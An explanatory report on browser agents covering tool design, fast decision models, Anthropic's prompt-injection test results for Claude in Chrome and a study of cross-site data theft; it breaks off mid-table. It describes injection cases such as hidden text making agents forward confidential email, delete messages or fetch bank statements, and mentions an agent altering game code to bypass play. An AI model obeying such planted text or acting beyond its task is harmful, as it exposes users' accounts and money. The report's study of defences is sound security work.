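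The same study shows how far a code-writing agent may depart from normal use of a website. GPT-5.5 had to test a shooting game in which a boss appears after about two minutes. Instead of playing, it changed the game's code to access private variables, moved the timer forward and reduced the boss's health. It found two bugs this way. This is legitimate and clever in software testing, but on a shop's website the same habit could lead an agent to change something that no customer can change through the page. *DarwinX* gave its agent similar freedom and audited every run to make sure it had completed its tasks by valid means.

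A smaller comparison tests the choice between scripts and tool calls more directly. In *We Tried Different Ways to Give Claude Code Access to a Web Browser*, Mangabo used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test an application with two tools. One was dev-browser, which runs Playwright scripts written by the model, and the other was Anthropic's Chrome extension, which the model operates one call at a time. A long workflow, from creating an account to publishing a document, took 15 minutes with dev-browser and 32 with the extension. On a short styling task, the extension was slightly faster and used fewer tokens. Mangabo puts the break-even point at roughly 15 to 20 actions. But this was one team's trial with few runs, and newer models have since replaced the one it used.

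The most direct test of Browser Harness comes from its maker. In October 2026 Browser Use ran the same agent, Codex with the small model GPT-6 Luna, on 100 tasks with four different browser tools. All four controlled the same type of fresh cloud browser:

| Tool | Mean score (out of 100) | Fully solved | Median input tokens | Median model cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Harness | 60.4 | 11% | 2.1 million | $0.042 | 9.0 min |
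| Playwright MCP | 60.0 | 11% | 4.4 million | $0.066 | 8.3 min |
| Chrome DevTools MCP | 61.0 | 11% | 6.7 million | $0.097 | 8.7 min |
| agent-browser | 56.3 | 9% | 3.3 million | $0.056 | 11.2 min |

The company says no tool wins on score. Browser Harness used less than half as many tokens as Playwright MCP and cost about a third less, but it was slightly slower. The company wrote the tasks and ran each one only once per tool, so the benchmark could have missed a difference of a few points. Still, a vendor has little reason to publish a tie with its competitors, which makes this result more credible than most vendor benchmarks.

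The tie weakens the argument against wrappers. The tasks were hard enough to leave plenty of room for improvement, so Browser Harness should have scored higher if predefined functions seriously constrained the model. GPT-6 Luna may be too weak to benefit, as the results for GLM-5V-Turbo might suggest. Even so, the evidence for lower token use is much better than the evidence for greater ability. Using fewer tokens doesn't always make the work faster, either. Ranger's *The Hidden Cost of Fewer Tokens* compared the same Playwright functions as an MCP server and as terminal commands, and the MCP version used more tokens but finished sooner.

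### Rival designs keep some wrappers for safety

Wrappers can help a model do things it doesn't know how to do, and they can also stop it from doing things it shouldn't. Zunic's argument is almost entirely about the first use. A model that can click without help may still need limits on what it clicks, which is partly why several rival tools keep predefined functions or other restrictions.

| Tool | What the model sends | Browser it normally uses | Notable limit |
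|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Harness | Python code and CDP commands | The user's running Chrome | The core files are now off limits to the agent |
| dev-browser | Playwright scripts | The user's running Chrome or a new one | Scripts can use files only in one folder |
| Playwright MCP | Calls to predefined functions, including one for code | A separate profile | The developer can choose which groups of functions to offer |
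| Cua Driver | Calls to predefined functions | A separate temporary profile | A policy set at launch can restrict sites, functions and files |

The details about dev-browser come from Skila, a directory of agent tools. When a commenter on Hacker News asked for cases where dev-browser fails and Browser Harness works, the team's reply didn't include any.

*Blending the best of computer and browser use, without a Chrome extension* (Bonacci, 2026) describes the clearest alternative, Cua Driver, which uses CDP but never gives the model direct access to it. The model can request only declared actions, such as browser_click. Before changing anything on a page, the program confirms that the browser tab and the window on the screen are the same one. References to page elements expire when the page navigates or the agent takes a new snapshot, which reduces the risk of acting on outdated information.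 If the program can't determine what an action would affect, it rejects the request and returns an explanation.

Cua Driver's recommended setup is a temporary profile that contains none of the user's logins. The agent can use a signed-in profile only if the user or the surrounding application explicitly grants permission, and it cannot raise its own permission level during a run. Bonacci's sample policy also withholds general mouse and keyboard control of the desktop, because an agent could use it to get around the list of permitted sites. Users can still turn off all of these checks at launch.

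This cautious approach has not been proven to perform better. Bonacci's company compared the same agent with and without the CDP functions on 37 tasks from OSWorld 2.0. The version with CDP did better on two tasks, worse on one, and tied on the other 34. The average cost was $7.57 with CDP and $4.49 without it. In one task the agent spent 79 of its 80 actions clicking and never produced the document it had to write, which illustrates that precise clicking can't make up for poor planning. Both versions scored close to zero overall, so the test is weak evidence about which interface is better.

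Some researchers want to move further away from low-level control. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026), a position paper, proposes that agents call functions with defined inputs, such as "order this item", instead of working out a series of clicks. The harness can then distinguish an order from a search before the action runs, which it often can't do with a click or a block of code.

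### Objections at the launch and what has changed

Several commenters on Hacker News worried about the safety of users' accounts. One advised never running agents on one's main computer. Another posted a mock prompt injection that told the agent to empty the user's bank accounts. LarsenCC, who answered many comments for the team, replied that it "would be crazy if Opus 4.7 let this happen". That amounts to trusting the model to recognize an attack. This is a weak defence because the tool connects to a logged-in browser by default, and even the strongest models sometimes obey instructions on a page.

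Browser Harness users still approve access to the whole browser by default, according to Browser Use's comparison of its product with others. Anthropic's and OpenAI's Chrome extensions ask for permission site by site, and Playwright's extension can share only chosen tabs. In the birthday example, whole-browser access would also have covered any bank or email account open in the same profile. Browser Use recommends Playwright for testing in a clean browser with no personal logins.

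Another concern was that Browser Harness is designed to let the agent edit its own code. One commenter argued that this was nothing new, because any agent that works in a folder of files can change its own code. Another replied that the agent would first need permission, which would be unusual for one that only has to connect to a browser. LarsenCC explained that "self-healing" meant adding a missing helper during a task, but didn't address how anyone would review the new code.

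Browser Use has since narrowed this freedom. By mid-2026, when the harness had grown to about 1,000 lines, the company described its core package as "protected" and had moved the agent's own helpers to a separate file. An agent can still write itself an upload function, but it is no longer supposed to alter the code that maintains the connection. A coding agent with permission to write anywhere on the computer could in principle change the core as well.

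Agents can also write notes on how particular websites work, so that later agents don't have to rediscover the same details. Users can contribute these notes to the project for others to use. But shared notes are instructions from strangers, and a malicious or mistaken one could misdirect every agent that reads it. Browser Use disables the notes by default.

A commenter also suggested that "Terms of Service Violation" would be a good name for the new approach. LarsenCC replied that users, not browsers, accept a site's terms, which leaves the responsibility with the user. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity involves a similar issue.

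The most specific complaint came from a commenter called mattaustin, who had reported a remote code execution flaw, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, about 40 days earlier and had heard nothing. The report concerned the older Browser Use library, not Browser Harness. About 14 hours after it was posted, the comment still had no reply, although the team had answered others. In July 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Browser-Use package* listed a 2025 flaw but not this one. That doesn't settle whether the report was valid or whether the team has fixed the problem, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory.

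The 2025 flaw shows that wrappers can also fail as safeguards. The library let developers list the sites an agent could visit, but it misread certain web addresses, so an agent could reach sites outside the list. Browser Harness has since become more closely tied to that library. As of November 2026, Browser Use describes the harness as the engine inside its main product, though it still labels the package "alpha", an early stage of development. The company now also offers the harness's helpers as predefined MCP functions for agents that work by tool calls.

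## Choosing each click without writing text: Jev and Karpo Browser

A script saves time because one call to the model covers many actions, but it works only when the steps are predictable. On a site where a pop-up may appear or a seat map may load late, the agent has to keep checking the page and choosing its next action, often 20 times or more in a task. Developers can speed up such tasks by making each choice faster. Since September 2026, several have done so with decision models, which choose actions without writing text.

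### How Jev makes a decision

A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through its network. It may write a few hundred tokens of reasoning before it requests a click. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) lists further drawbacks. Software has to extract the decision from the generated text, the model's probability for its answer is usually unavailable or unreliable, and the developer pays for every token.

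Jev, from TypeSafe AI, answers questions without writing text. TypeSafe released it in early access on September 15, 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* explains that a developer sends Jev a "state" (the information to judge) and one or more questions. A Choice question asks for one option from a list, a Score question asks for a rating, and a "Noul" question asks whether a statement is true. Jev evaluates all the questions in parallel, so extra questions barely change the response time.

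*S1-Evo* (2026), a paper on attacks against decision models, expresses the process as

$$(P, C) = f(S, R, \mathcal{O}), \qquad \hat{y} = \pi(P)$$

Here *S* is the state, *R* the developer's rules and *O* the set of options. In one pass, the model *f* returns *P* and sometimes *C*, a separate estimate of its confidence. For a Choice question, *P* is a probability for each option. The developer's software then applies a rule π, such as "take the most probable option", to get the decision *ŷ*. If *C* is below a set threshold, the software sends the decision for review instead of acting on it.

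In the kettle example, the state would include the text of the checkout page, and the options might be "Confirm order", "Edit basket" and "wait". Jev might give them probabilities of 0.91, 0.05 and 0.04, and the harness would click "Confirm order". But the harness should use ordinary code, which can compare numbers reliably, rather than Jev to check that $48 is less than $50. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that, according to TypeSafe's documentation, Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic.

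Jev is cheap and fast. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, and a median response time of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds. In one timed example, Jev answered four questions about a customer's complaint in 0.45 seconds, while the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds to write its answers.

Competitors followed within weeks. Microsoft released its version in October (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*), and OpenAI now sells a similar service based on GPT-6 Luna.

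### How often decision models choose correctly

TypeSafe launched Jev without publishing benchmark scores, so the best evidence comes from outside the company. Deußer and colleagues tested it on 37 tasks, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) summarizes their results. Jev scored 95–99% on several established benchmarks, and its accuracy held steady when the researchers reordered the options. Its probabilities for Choice questions were also well calibrated, meaning answers with a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. It did worse on tasks with many similar labels, which could matter on a page full of similar links.

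*Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) compared Jev with Laya, a decision model with downloadable weights, on decisions that agent software makes. Jev was significantly more accurate on nine of 11 kinds of decision. Jev picked the one correct tool from 50 similar ones 98% of the time, and Laya did so 31% of the time. Laya also changed 30% of its answers when Li reversed the order of the options. Results for one decision model are therefore weak evidence about another.

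A browser agent also needs a way to reject every option, because sometimes nothing on the page leads to the goal. In *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, Zinner (2026) tested whether four of Jev's competitors could do this. All four chose "none of these" whenever the right answer was missing. In a harder test, they had to distinguish a missing answer from insufficient information. When the answer was missing, two models recognized this in all 12 cases, but another in only four. An agent that confuses the two might keep gathering information when it should leave the page, or leave when it should gather more.

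Browser Use has built an agent called *jev-ultrafast* around Jev. Its harness turns each page into a numbered table of elements, and Jev picks both the operation and its target in a single request. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) cites a published result in which the agent completed a flight search in 7.1 seconds. That is very fast, but a single search doesn't show that the agent is reliable.

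### Karpo Browser divides the work between two models

Jev can't write a search query or plan a trip, so an agent that does either also needs a language model. In November 2026, the startup Karpo released a browser agent that combines Jev with a language model. 新浪科技's *Karpo开源快思考浏览器Agent* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina Tech, describes the design and reports Karpo's test results.

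The general model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by default, interprets the user's request and sets a goal, such as "find an available seat for Friday and stop at the results page". It also prepares any text the agent will need to enter in forms. The decision model, Karpo Decision 27B Act, has 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. For each decision, it receives a screenshot, a numbered list of the page's elements, the current goal and the last five actions. It scores every possible action in one pass, and the harness carries out the highest-scoring one. The general model later reads the results and checks whether the agent has met the goal.

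Karpo trained the small model on 551,102 multiple-choice questions from recordings of real websites. A larger model labelled the correct answers, using human actions as a reference. For about a fifth of the training steps, Karpo removed the screenshot so that the model would learn to work from the page's text alone.

Karpo Browser's design shortens the wait in the screenshot loop, but in normal use it still takes a screenshot for every decision. The agent described in Browser Use's *speed matters* takes screenshots only when it needs them because, according to the company, most web navigation doesn't require vision.

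### What the speed and cost figures show

Karpo tested the agent on Browserbase Benchmark v2, a set of tasks on real websites. A task took an average of 21.9 page actions and 3.1 handovers of a goal. The small model needed a median of 0.95 seconds per decision, including the network delay. The general model averaged about 3.4 seconds per turn and wrote 476 tokens. If one model or the other made all 21.9 decisions, they would take

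$$21.9 \times 3.4 \approx 74 \text{ seconds} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 21.9 \times 0.95 \approx 21 \text{ seconds}$$

The real saving is smaller, because the small model performed only about 78% of the actions. If the general model took 3.4 seconds for each of the others, the total would be about 33 seconds. These estimates are rough because they mix a median with an average, and because the general model uses some of its turns to plan and read rather than to choose a click.

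According to Sina Tech, the small model's decisions accounted for 14% of the total time per task, so speeding them up further could save at most another 14%. The general model and the browser now take up most of the time. ComputeSDK's *Browser Throughput*, which compares companies that rent out browsers, found that a screenshot and a click took about 0.46 seconds in total with the best-scoring company and about 3.4 seconds with the worst. At those speeds, the browser can take longer than the model.

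Karpo also compared its agent with Claude Fable 5.2. Karpo Browser was about as accurate, took roughly half the time and cost about 8% as much, at around 0.6 yuan (less than 10 US cents) per task. The small decision model accounted for only 13% of that cost and the general model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for the rest, so the saving depends heavily on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash being cheap. Users who choose Claude or GPT as the general model instead would lose much of the saving. A comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash working alone would better show what the decision model contributes.

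The savings that developers report for decision models also warrant caution. Li first calculated that one arrangement would cut costs by 23.9%, then noticed that the figure left out the cost of a preliminary check. The correct saving was 4.3%.

### A link that vanished before the click

Sina Tech's writer also tried the agent on several tasks. In one, it had to find Karpo Browser's licence on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On the fourth step, the small model chose the link to the project, but the page redrew before the harness could click, and that link no longer existed. The model chose the link again, waited for the next page and opened the licence. The task took eight steps and 23.57 seconds, of which the models used 10.48.

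The failure did little harm because the harness detected that the element was gone. Faster decisions make such changes less likely, but a page can still change within one second.

The model's confidence was above 0.99 at every step of this task, including the click that failed. The score measures how well an option fits the page in the screenshot, so it can't reflect later changes to the page. On other tasks the model chose correctly with lower confidence, scoring 0.743 when it decided to wait for a shopping cart to load, and 0.49 and 0.38 for two clicks on the video site Bilibili. If the harness had sent every decision below 0.8 for review, it would have delayed these three correct choices and let the failed click through. A handful of runs can't show how common this is, but Li also found that a threshold meant to miss 5% of problem cases missed up to 17% of new ones.

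Deciding faster doesn't make an agent's choices more accurate, and small error rates add up over a long task. If each of 21.9 actions has an independent 99% chance of being right, the agent completes all of them without a mistake about 80% of the time. At 95% per action, that falls to about 33%. Agents can often recover from a mistake, as this one did, but the extra steps can use up the time that faster decisions saved. The final version of the small model completed only 35.3% of instructions on Karpo's own test set, Karpo BrowserBench.

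The agent can also finish a purchase without the general model checking it. In another of Sina Tech's trials, it logged in to a site, added an item to the cart, filled in three fields and confirmed the order. This took 14 steps and 21.46 seconds. The agent's fast model made every decision, including the one to order, and left no written reasoning for a supervisor to read.

### Prompt injection

No one, including Karpo, appears to have published a test of Karpo Browser against prompt injection. Researchers have started to study attacks on decision models more generally, in *S1-Evo* and in *DICE* (2026), which concerns models of the same type as Jev. A model that writes no text may still be vulnerable to manipulation.

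A decision model is usefully limited to choosing from the list it receives, so it can't compose an email containing the user's private data or make up a web address. The harness can also leave "Confirm order" off the list until the user has approved the purchase, and the decision model can't add it back. In Browser Harness, by contrast, the agent wrote the missing upload function itself.

But in a browser, much of the wording in the list, including button labels and link text, comes from the website, as does everything in the screenshot. Someone who controls part of a page can influence the input the model uses to score the options, and one bad choice can delete a file or place an order. The harness would also have to recognize a dangerous button whatever the site calls it.

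Karpo's general model is exposed too, because it reads web pages and writes the small model's goals. If text on a page misled the general model, it could pass on the attacker's goal in place of the user's, and the small model could carry it out quickly and accurately. In 30 of Karpo's 306 test runs, the general model finished the task without the small one, by opening pages and reading them, so limits on the small model's options would not have applied.

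Decision models may also be useful for defence, since they are cheap enough to check every page for suspicious instructions. Li included this check among the 11 kinds of decision. The models' false-alarm rate at first seemed to depend on the channel the text came through, but the difference disappeared when Li used material typical of each channel. Developers using such a filter should therefore test it on real web pages, including harmless ones that contain instructions.

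## Web pages that give the agent orders: the tests of Claude in Chrome

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, since August 2025. The rate has fallen from 23.6% in the first test to zero for most of Anthropic's 2026 models with every safeguard on. But Anthropic changed the test during that period, and a harder test raised one model's rate about twelvefold.

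### Why a model mistakes page text for an order

A language model receives the user's request and the page's text as one sequence of tokens. Markers separate the two, and companies train their models to obey the user and treat the page's text as information. But this is only a learned tendency, and it sometimes fails.

Users often want the agent to follow some of the instructions on a page, so developers can't solve the problem by training a model to ignore them all. A user may ask the agent to work through a shared to-do list or do what a colleague's email requests. The model has to judge which instructions the user would approve of. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives the example of an innocent-looking to-do list with invisible instructions for Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and share them in the document.

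A logged-in session makes such a mistake much more harmful. A stranger who can't read the user's email can still send them a message. If the user then asks an agent to deal with the inbox, the stranger's text reaches a model that can open all the other messages and send new ones. Anthropic describes an email that looks like a business inquiry but contains hidden text that makes the agent forward confidential emails before it drafts the replies the user wanted.

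An attacker doesn't need a particular victim. Anthropic points out that the same email, sent to a thousand inboxes, can reach every agent that summarizes one of those inboxes. An agent with several accounts open can also carry data from one site to another. University of Washington researchers studied this danger in seven browsers.

### What the model reads and the user doesn't

How hidden text reaches the model depends on how the agent reads the page. A screenshot leaves out hidden form fields, but an attacker can still put text in an image, or make text so small or faint that a person misses it while the model reads it.

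An accessibility snapshot doesn't record colours, so white text on a white background looks the same to the model as any other text. The snapshot can also include descriptions meant for screen readers that the page never displays, but it normally omits elements that the page hides completely.

An agent with full access to the DOM can read those too, including hidden form fields. But an agent that writes code doesn't have to read everything. In the kettle example, a script that returns only the order total gives an attacker very little room for instructions. The agent usually has to inspect the page before it can write such a script, though, and hidden text can mislead it then.

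Claude in Chrome takes screenshots and reads page text, so it is exposed to attacks through both images and text. It can also receive a page's web address and tab title, which users rarely read closely. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports a separate test of four attack types specific to browsers, including hidden form fields, web addresses and tab titles. These attacks succeeded in 35.7% of attempts before Anthropic added new safeguards and in 0% of attempts afterwards. Four attack types can't cover every place where a page can hide text.

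### Anthropic's results from 2025 and 2026

The main published results come from tests of different sizes and difficulty:

| Date | Model | Size of test | Could the attacker adapt? | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not named | 123 cases from 29 scenarios | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 attempts per scenario | Yes | 8.0% | 1.4% |
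| By late August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Not stated | Not stated | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| By late August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | Not stated | 3.8% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | No | 2.64% | 0% |

The August 2025 figures come from Anthropic's own attack tests, which it published as it began a pilot with 1,000 subscribers. In one successful attack, Claude read an email disguised as a security message, followed its instructions to delete the user's messages, and did not ask first. Anthropic then improved Claude's standing instructions on sensitive data, blocked it from some kinds of sites, including financial services, and began testing classifiers to detect suspicious content. With these safeguards, Claude recognized the email as a likely phishing attempt.

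Anthropic ran all these tests in an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude asked the user for approval much less often. By default, it asked before high-risk actions such as buying something or sharing personal data. The 11.2% is therefore the success rate of deliberate attacks on an agent with little supervision, not the share of all browsing sessions that went wrong. Willison (2025), a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", still called it "a catastrophic failure rate", which was reasonable because a successful attack could empty an inbox.

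### An attacker that could adapt

For the November 2025 test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that could try many techniques already known to work and combine them. Each result is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. At 100 attempts per scenario, the test would have needed at least about 32 scenarios.

The pilot's safeguards had halved the attacks' success rate in Anthropic's earlier test, but against this attacker they reduced it by less than a quarter for each of the four models tested. For Opus 4.5, the rate fell only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Improved classifiers and changes to how Claude responds when they detect something then brought the rate down to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 and around 2% for the other three models.

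Anthropic expanded access to the extension from the pilot to all Max plan subscribers, but wrote that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection". It added that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do, and the next test supported this.

### A harder test of the same model

By late August 2026, Anthropic had retired its original test because no attack in it succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without added safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the test that replaced it uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

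Anthropic also ran Opus 4.5 on the new test, with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. Attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% in the original results. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because Anthropic had also changed the grading and allowed the model to reason before acting. But the new grading produces fewer false positives, which should have lowered the rate, so the attacks were probably much better. The 1.4% was accurate for one automated attacker but greatly understated what skilled people could do to the same agent.

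Newer models did far better on the harder test, partly because Anthropic had added a second layer of protection. Detectors called probes scan web content before Claude acts on it and warn Claude about likely injections, much as the classifiers in Anthropic's computer-use tool do. A separate classifier then compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. With both layers, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5.

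In the kettle example, the classifier should stop Claude from entering the user's address on an unrelated site. It would probably be worse at catching an injection that makes Claude choose a different seller, because buying from that seller also looks like part of the task. Such an attack can do less harm than one that empties an inbox, but a dishonest shop could still profit from it.

Anthropic calls the combination of probes and classifier "auto mode", and it has used the improved results to justify giving Claude more freedom. Claude in Chrome now approves actions by itself if it judges them safe, although users can switch this off. It can also open financial sites if the user gives permission, whereas the pilot version blocked them. An attack that gets past the safeguards could therefore do more damage than in 2025.

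### The 2026 system cards

Anthropic also publishes results in its system cards, which describe each new model's abilities and risks. VentureBeat reports that the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 covered 129 browser scenarios and gave an attack success rate of about 31% before safeguards. Two months later, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with auto mode on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

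The card for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes the test in more detail. Anthropic chose 110 scenarios in which the model was certain to encounter the attack, through a screenshot or the page's text, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. Without safeguards, at least one attack succeeded in ten scenarios against Fable 5.1, seven against Opus 5 and two against Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, only one attempt in the whole test succeeded, against Fable 5. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so these results don't cover its newest model.

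This test reused attacks that Anthropic had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the attackers couldn't adapt to the models being compared. The zeros therefore show that auto mode stops attacks designed for an older model, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who practises against auto mode itself. Claude in Chrome is available on every paid plan, so any subscriber can practise. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

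The best evidence on adaptive attackers comes from Anthropic's tests outside the browser, and it is mixed. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 14 scenarios in which Claude operates a computer through its screen. In 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded twice. When Gray Swan switched to a stronger attacker in coding tasks, however, the success rate against Fable 5.1 with probes on rose from 2.05% to 12.80%. Anthropic considers the coding test unusually favourable to the attacker, which trained on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked.

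The September card also shows how one safeguard can weaken another. If Fable 5.1 encounters certain material about cyberattacks or biology, Anthropic's software passes the request to an older model. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Opus 4.8, one of the older models, took over in about 120 attempts (11%), and roughly 17% of those attacks succeeded (20 in all). When Fable 5.1 handled the whole task, the rate was below 1%.

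### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose that each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and that the attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's help page gives an attack success rate of less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8 with current safeguards, based on a test that combines known techniques. At exactly 0.08%, the attacker would have about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 55% chance in 1,000.

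Real attempts aren't independent, because an attack that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. Repeated attempts therefore add less than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results from a more general test. A very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%.

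Fable 5.1's browser results follow a similar pattern. If its 2.64% attack success rate had applied equally to every scenario, attackers should have succeeded at least once in about 26 of the 110 scenarios. They did so in only ten, but 29 of the 100 attempts in those ten succeeded. An attacker who has found a weak spot therefore has a much better chance than the average suggests.

Attackers who don't care whom they harm can also target many users at once. If 1,000 agents read the same malicious email and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, ten will obey on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But the agents may all run the same model, so one email might fool almost none of them and another might fool hundreds.

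A measured rate of zero leaves some uncertainty too. If *n* independent trials produce no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. For the 1,100 attempts with auto mode on, that is 0.27%. Since attempts in the same scenario tend to have similar results, counting the 110 scenarios instead is safer and gives 2.7%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, not to new kinds that attackers might invent.

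### Attacks on live sites and tools that sites offer

Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that the danger is real. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported live web pages aimed at the payments that agents make, which shows that people are already trying to exploit agents for money. This report can't be compared directly with Anthropic's percentages, because finding a malicious page doesn't show how many agents visited it or what share of them obeyed. Another security company, LayerX, found that six AI browsing tools leaked data.

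In June 2026, Google's Chrome team warned about WebMCP, a way for websites to offer tools directly to agents. A shop might offer one tool for searching its products and another for placing an order, so the agent wouldn't have to find the right buttons. Such tools are close to the "typed actions" that some researchers recommend.

WebMCP's weakness is that the site writes the tools. The model reads each tool's name and description to decide when to use it, then reads whatever the tool returns. A malicious site can put instructions in any of these places. It could also describe a tool that places an order as one that checks a price, which would give the harness a false label for the action. WebMCP may make agents more reliable on honest sites, but it doesn't give them a way to identify malicious ones.

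### Can developers solve the problem inside the model?

Anthropic tries to keep reducing the risk by adding each new successful attack to a library, which it uses to train later models and improve its safeguards. The strongest evidence that this works comes from the tests of screen control. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, which is how many the September test used. In that test, attackers also had 200 attempts per scenario but succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two.

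Gray Swan's tests also suggest that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. Anthropic reports that on a set of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The set covers coding, other tools and screen control, but not browser agents specifically. Fable 5.1 did worst on screen control, at 4.1%.

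Few companies publish enough for readers to compare their browser agents. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported a single score against known attacks on connectors, which link a model to other services. Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic's long list of failures is therefore a sign of how much the company discloses, not evidence that Claude is easier to attack.

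Critics object that training can never guarantee that a model will always recognize an attack. Willison finds it hard to see how releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Developers partly agree. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic tells users that "The risk is not zero." Critics and developers disagree about whether a small remaining risk is acceptable.

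One argument for accepting the risk is that people still use email even though they also fall for phishing. But an attack that works on one copy of a model may work on all of them, while a criminal has to deceive people one at a time. Users also bear much of the risk, since Anthropic holds them responsible for everything Claude does in their browsers, including purchases.

Adding layers of AI helps, but the layers can share weaknesses. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat its probes and its action classifier independently. But according to its help page, the automatic check on actions can see the latest screenshot, which may include the attacker's text. Text that misleads Claude might therefore mislead the check too. The test results suggest this is rare with known attacks but can't rule it out for new ones.

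The critics are therefore right that safeguards inside the model can't guarantee safety, even though the developers have greatly reduced the risk. For actions that could do serious harm, it makes sense to add limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model, as Chrome, ceLLMate and SPIDES do in different ways. Users can also limit the damage by running Claude in a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, as Anthropic recommends. A hidden instruction to fetch the user's bank statements would then fail even if Claude obeyed it, because the browser wouldn't be logged in to the bank.

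## Reading across websites: the University of Washington study of seven browsers

Anthropic's advice to keep the agent logged out of the bank matters because an agent can carry information between websites that the browser keeps apart. Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tested seven browsers for this weakness in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). They concluded that in four of them, a malicious page could obtain another site's data if its text misled the agent. They carried out the theft on one of the four, ChatGPT Atlas.

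### A bank tab and a forum tab

Suppose a user has their bank account open in one tab and an online forum where anyone can post in another. Under the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, code from the forum can't read the balance on the bank's page, alter its transfer form or copy the cookie that keeps the user logged in. Even if the forum embedded the bank's page in a frame, its code couldn't read the frame's contents unless the bank allowed it.

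Browsers enforce the policy wherever a page's code requests another site's content or cookies. In a University of Washington announcement, Roesner recalls that in the 1990s a single visit to a bad website could expose a user to an attack. People can now open almost any site safely, in large part because of the policy.

But the policy restricts the code of websites, and an agent isn't part of any website. Suppose the user asks the agent whether some advice on the forum applies to their account. The agent reads both tabs, and the text of both goes into one input to the model. If a forum post contains a prompt injection that the model follows, the agent might post the account number in the thread. The policy wouldn't prevent this, because the forum's code never touched the bank's page and the browser treats the agent's actions like those of a user who reads one tab and types in another.

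Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when it holds authority from one party and uses it on behalf of another. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a paper on agents that authorize access not mentioned in the user's task, notes that researchers now apply the term to browser agents.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such a browser the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. This is a serious loss because the policy is a fixed rule that blocks the forum's code every time, whereas a model resists injections only with some probability.

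### How the tests worked

The researchers ran their experiments in late January and early February 2026, on a Mac, with the latest stable version of each product. They tested Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages, so there were eight configurations.

The researchers built small websites on two domains and gave each part of a page its own fact about a fictional person called Alice. They wrote on the main page that Alice liked cats, and in a frame embedded from the other domain that she liked horses. They then asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. Other animals in the answer showed whether it had read a second tab, hidden text, or text shown only to visitors with a certain cookie. Every product read pages as the logged-in user saw them, although Atlas in Agent Mode did so only in its "logged in" setting.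 A summary of a bank's page would therefore include the customer's own details.

Further tests checked whether the agents could read what the user had typed, including passwords that the page displays as dots, and whether they would fill in a text field:

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads what the user types | Types when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
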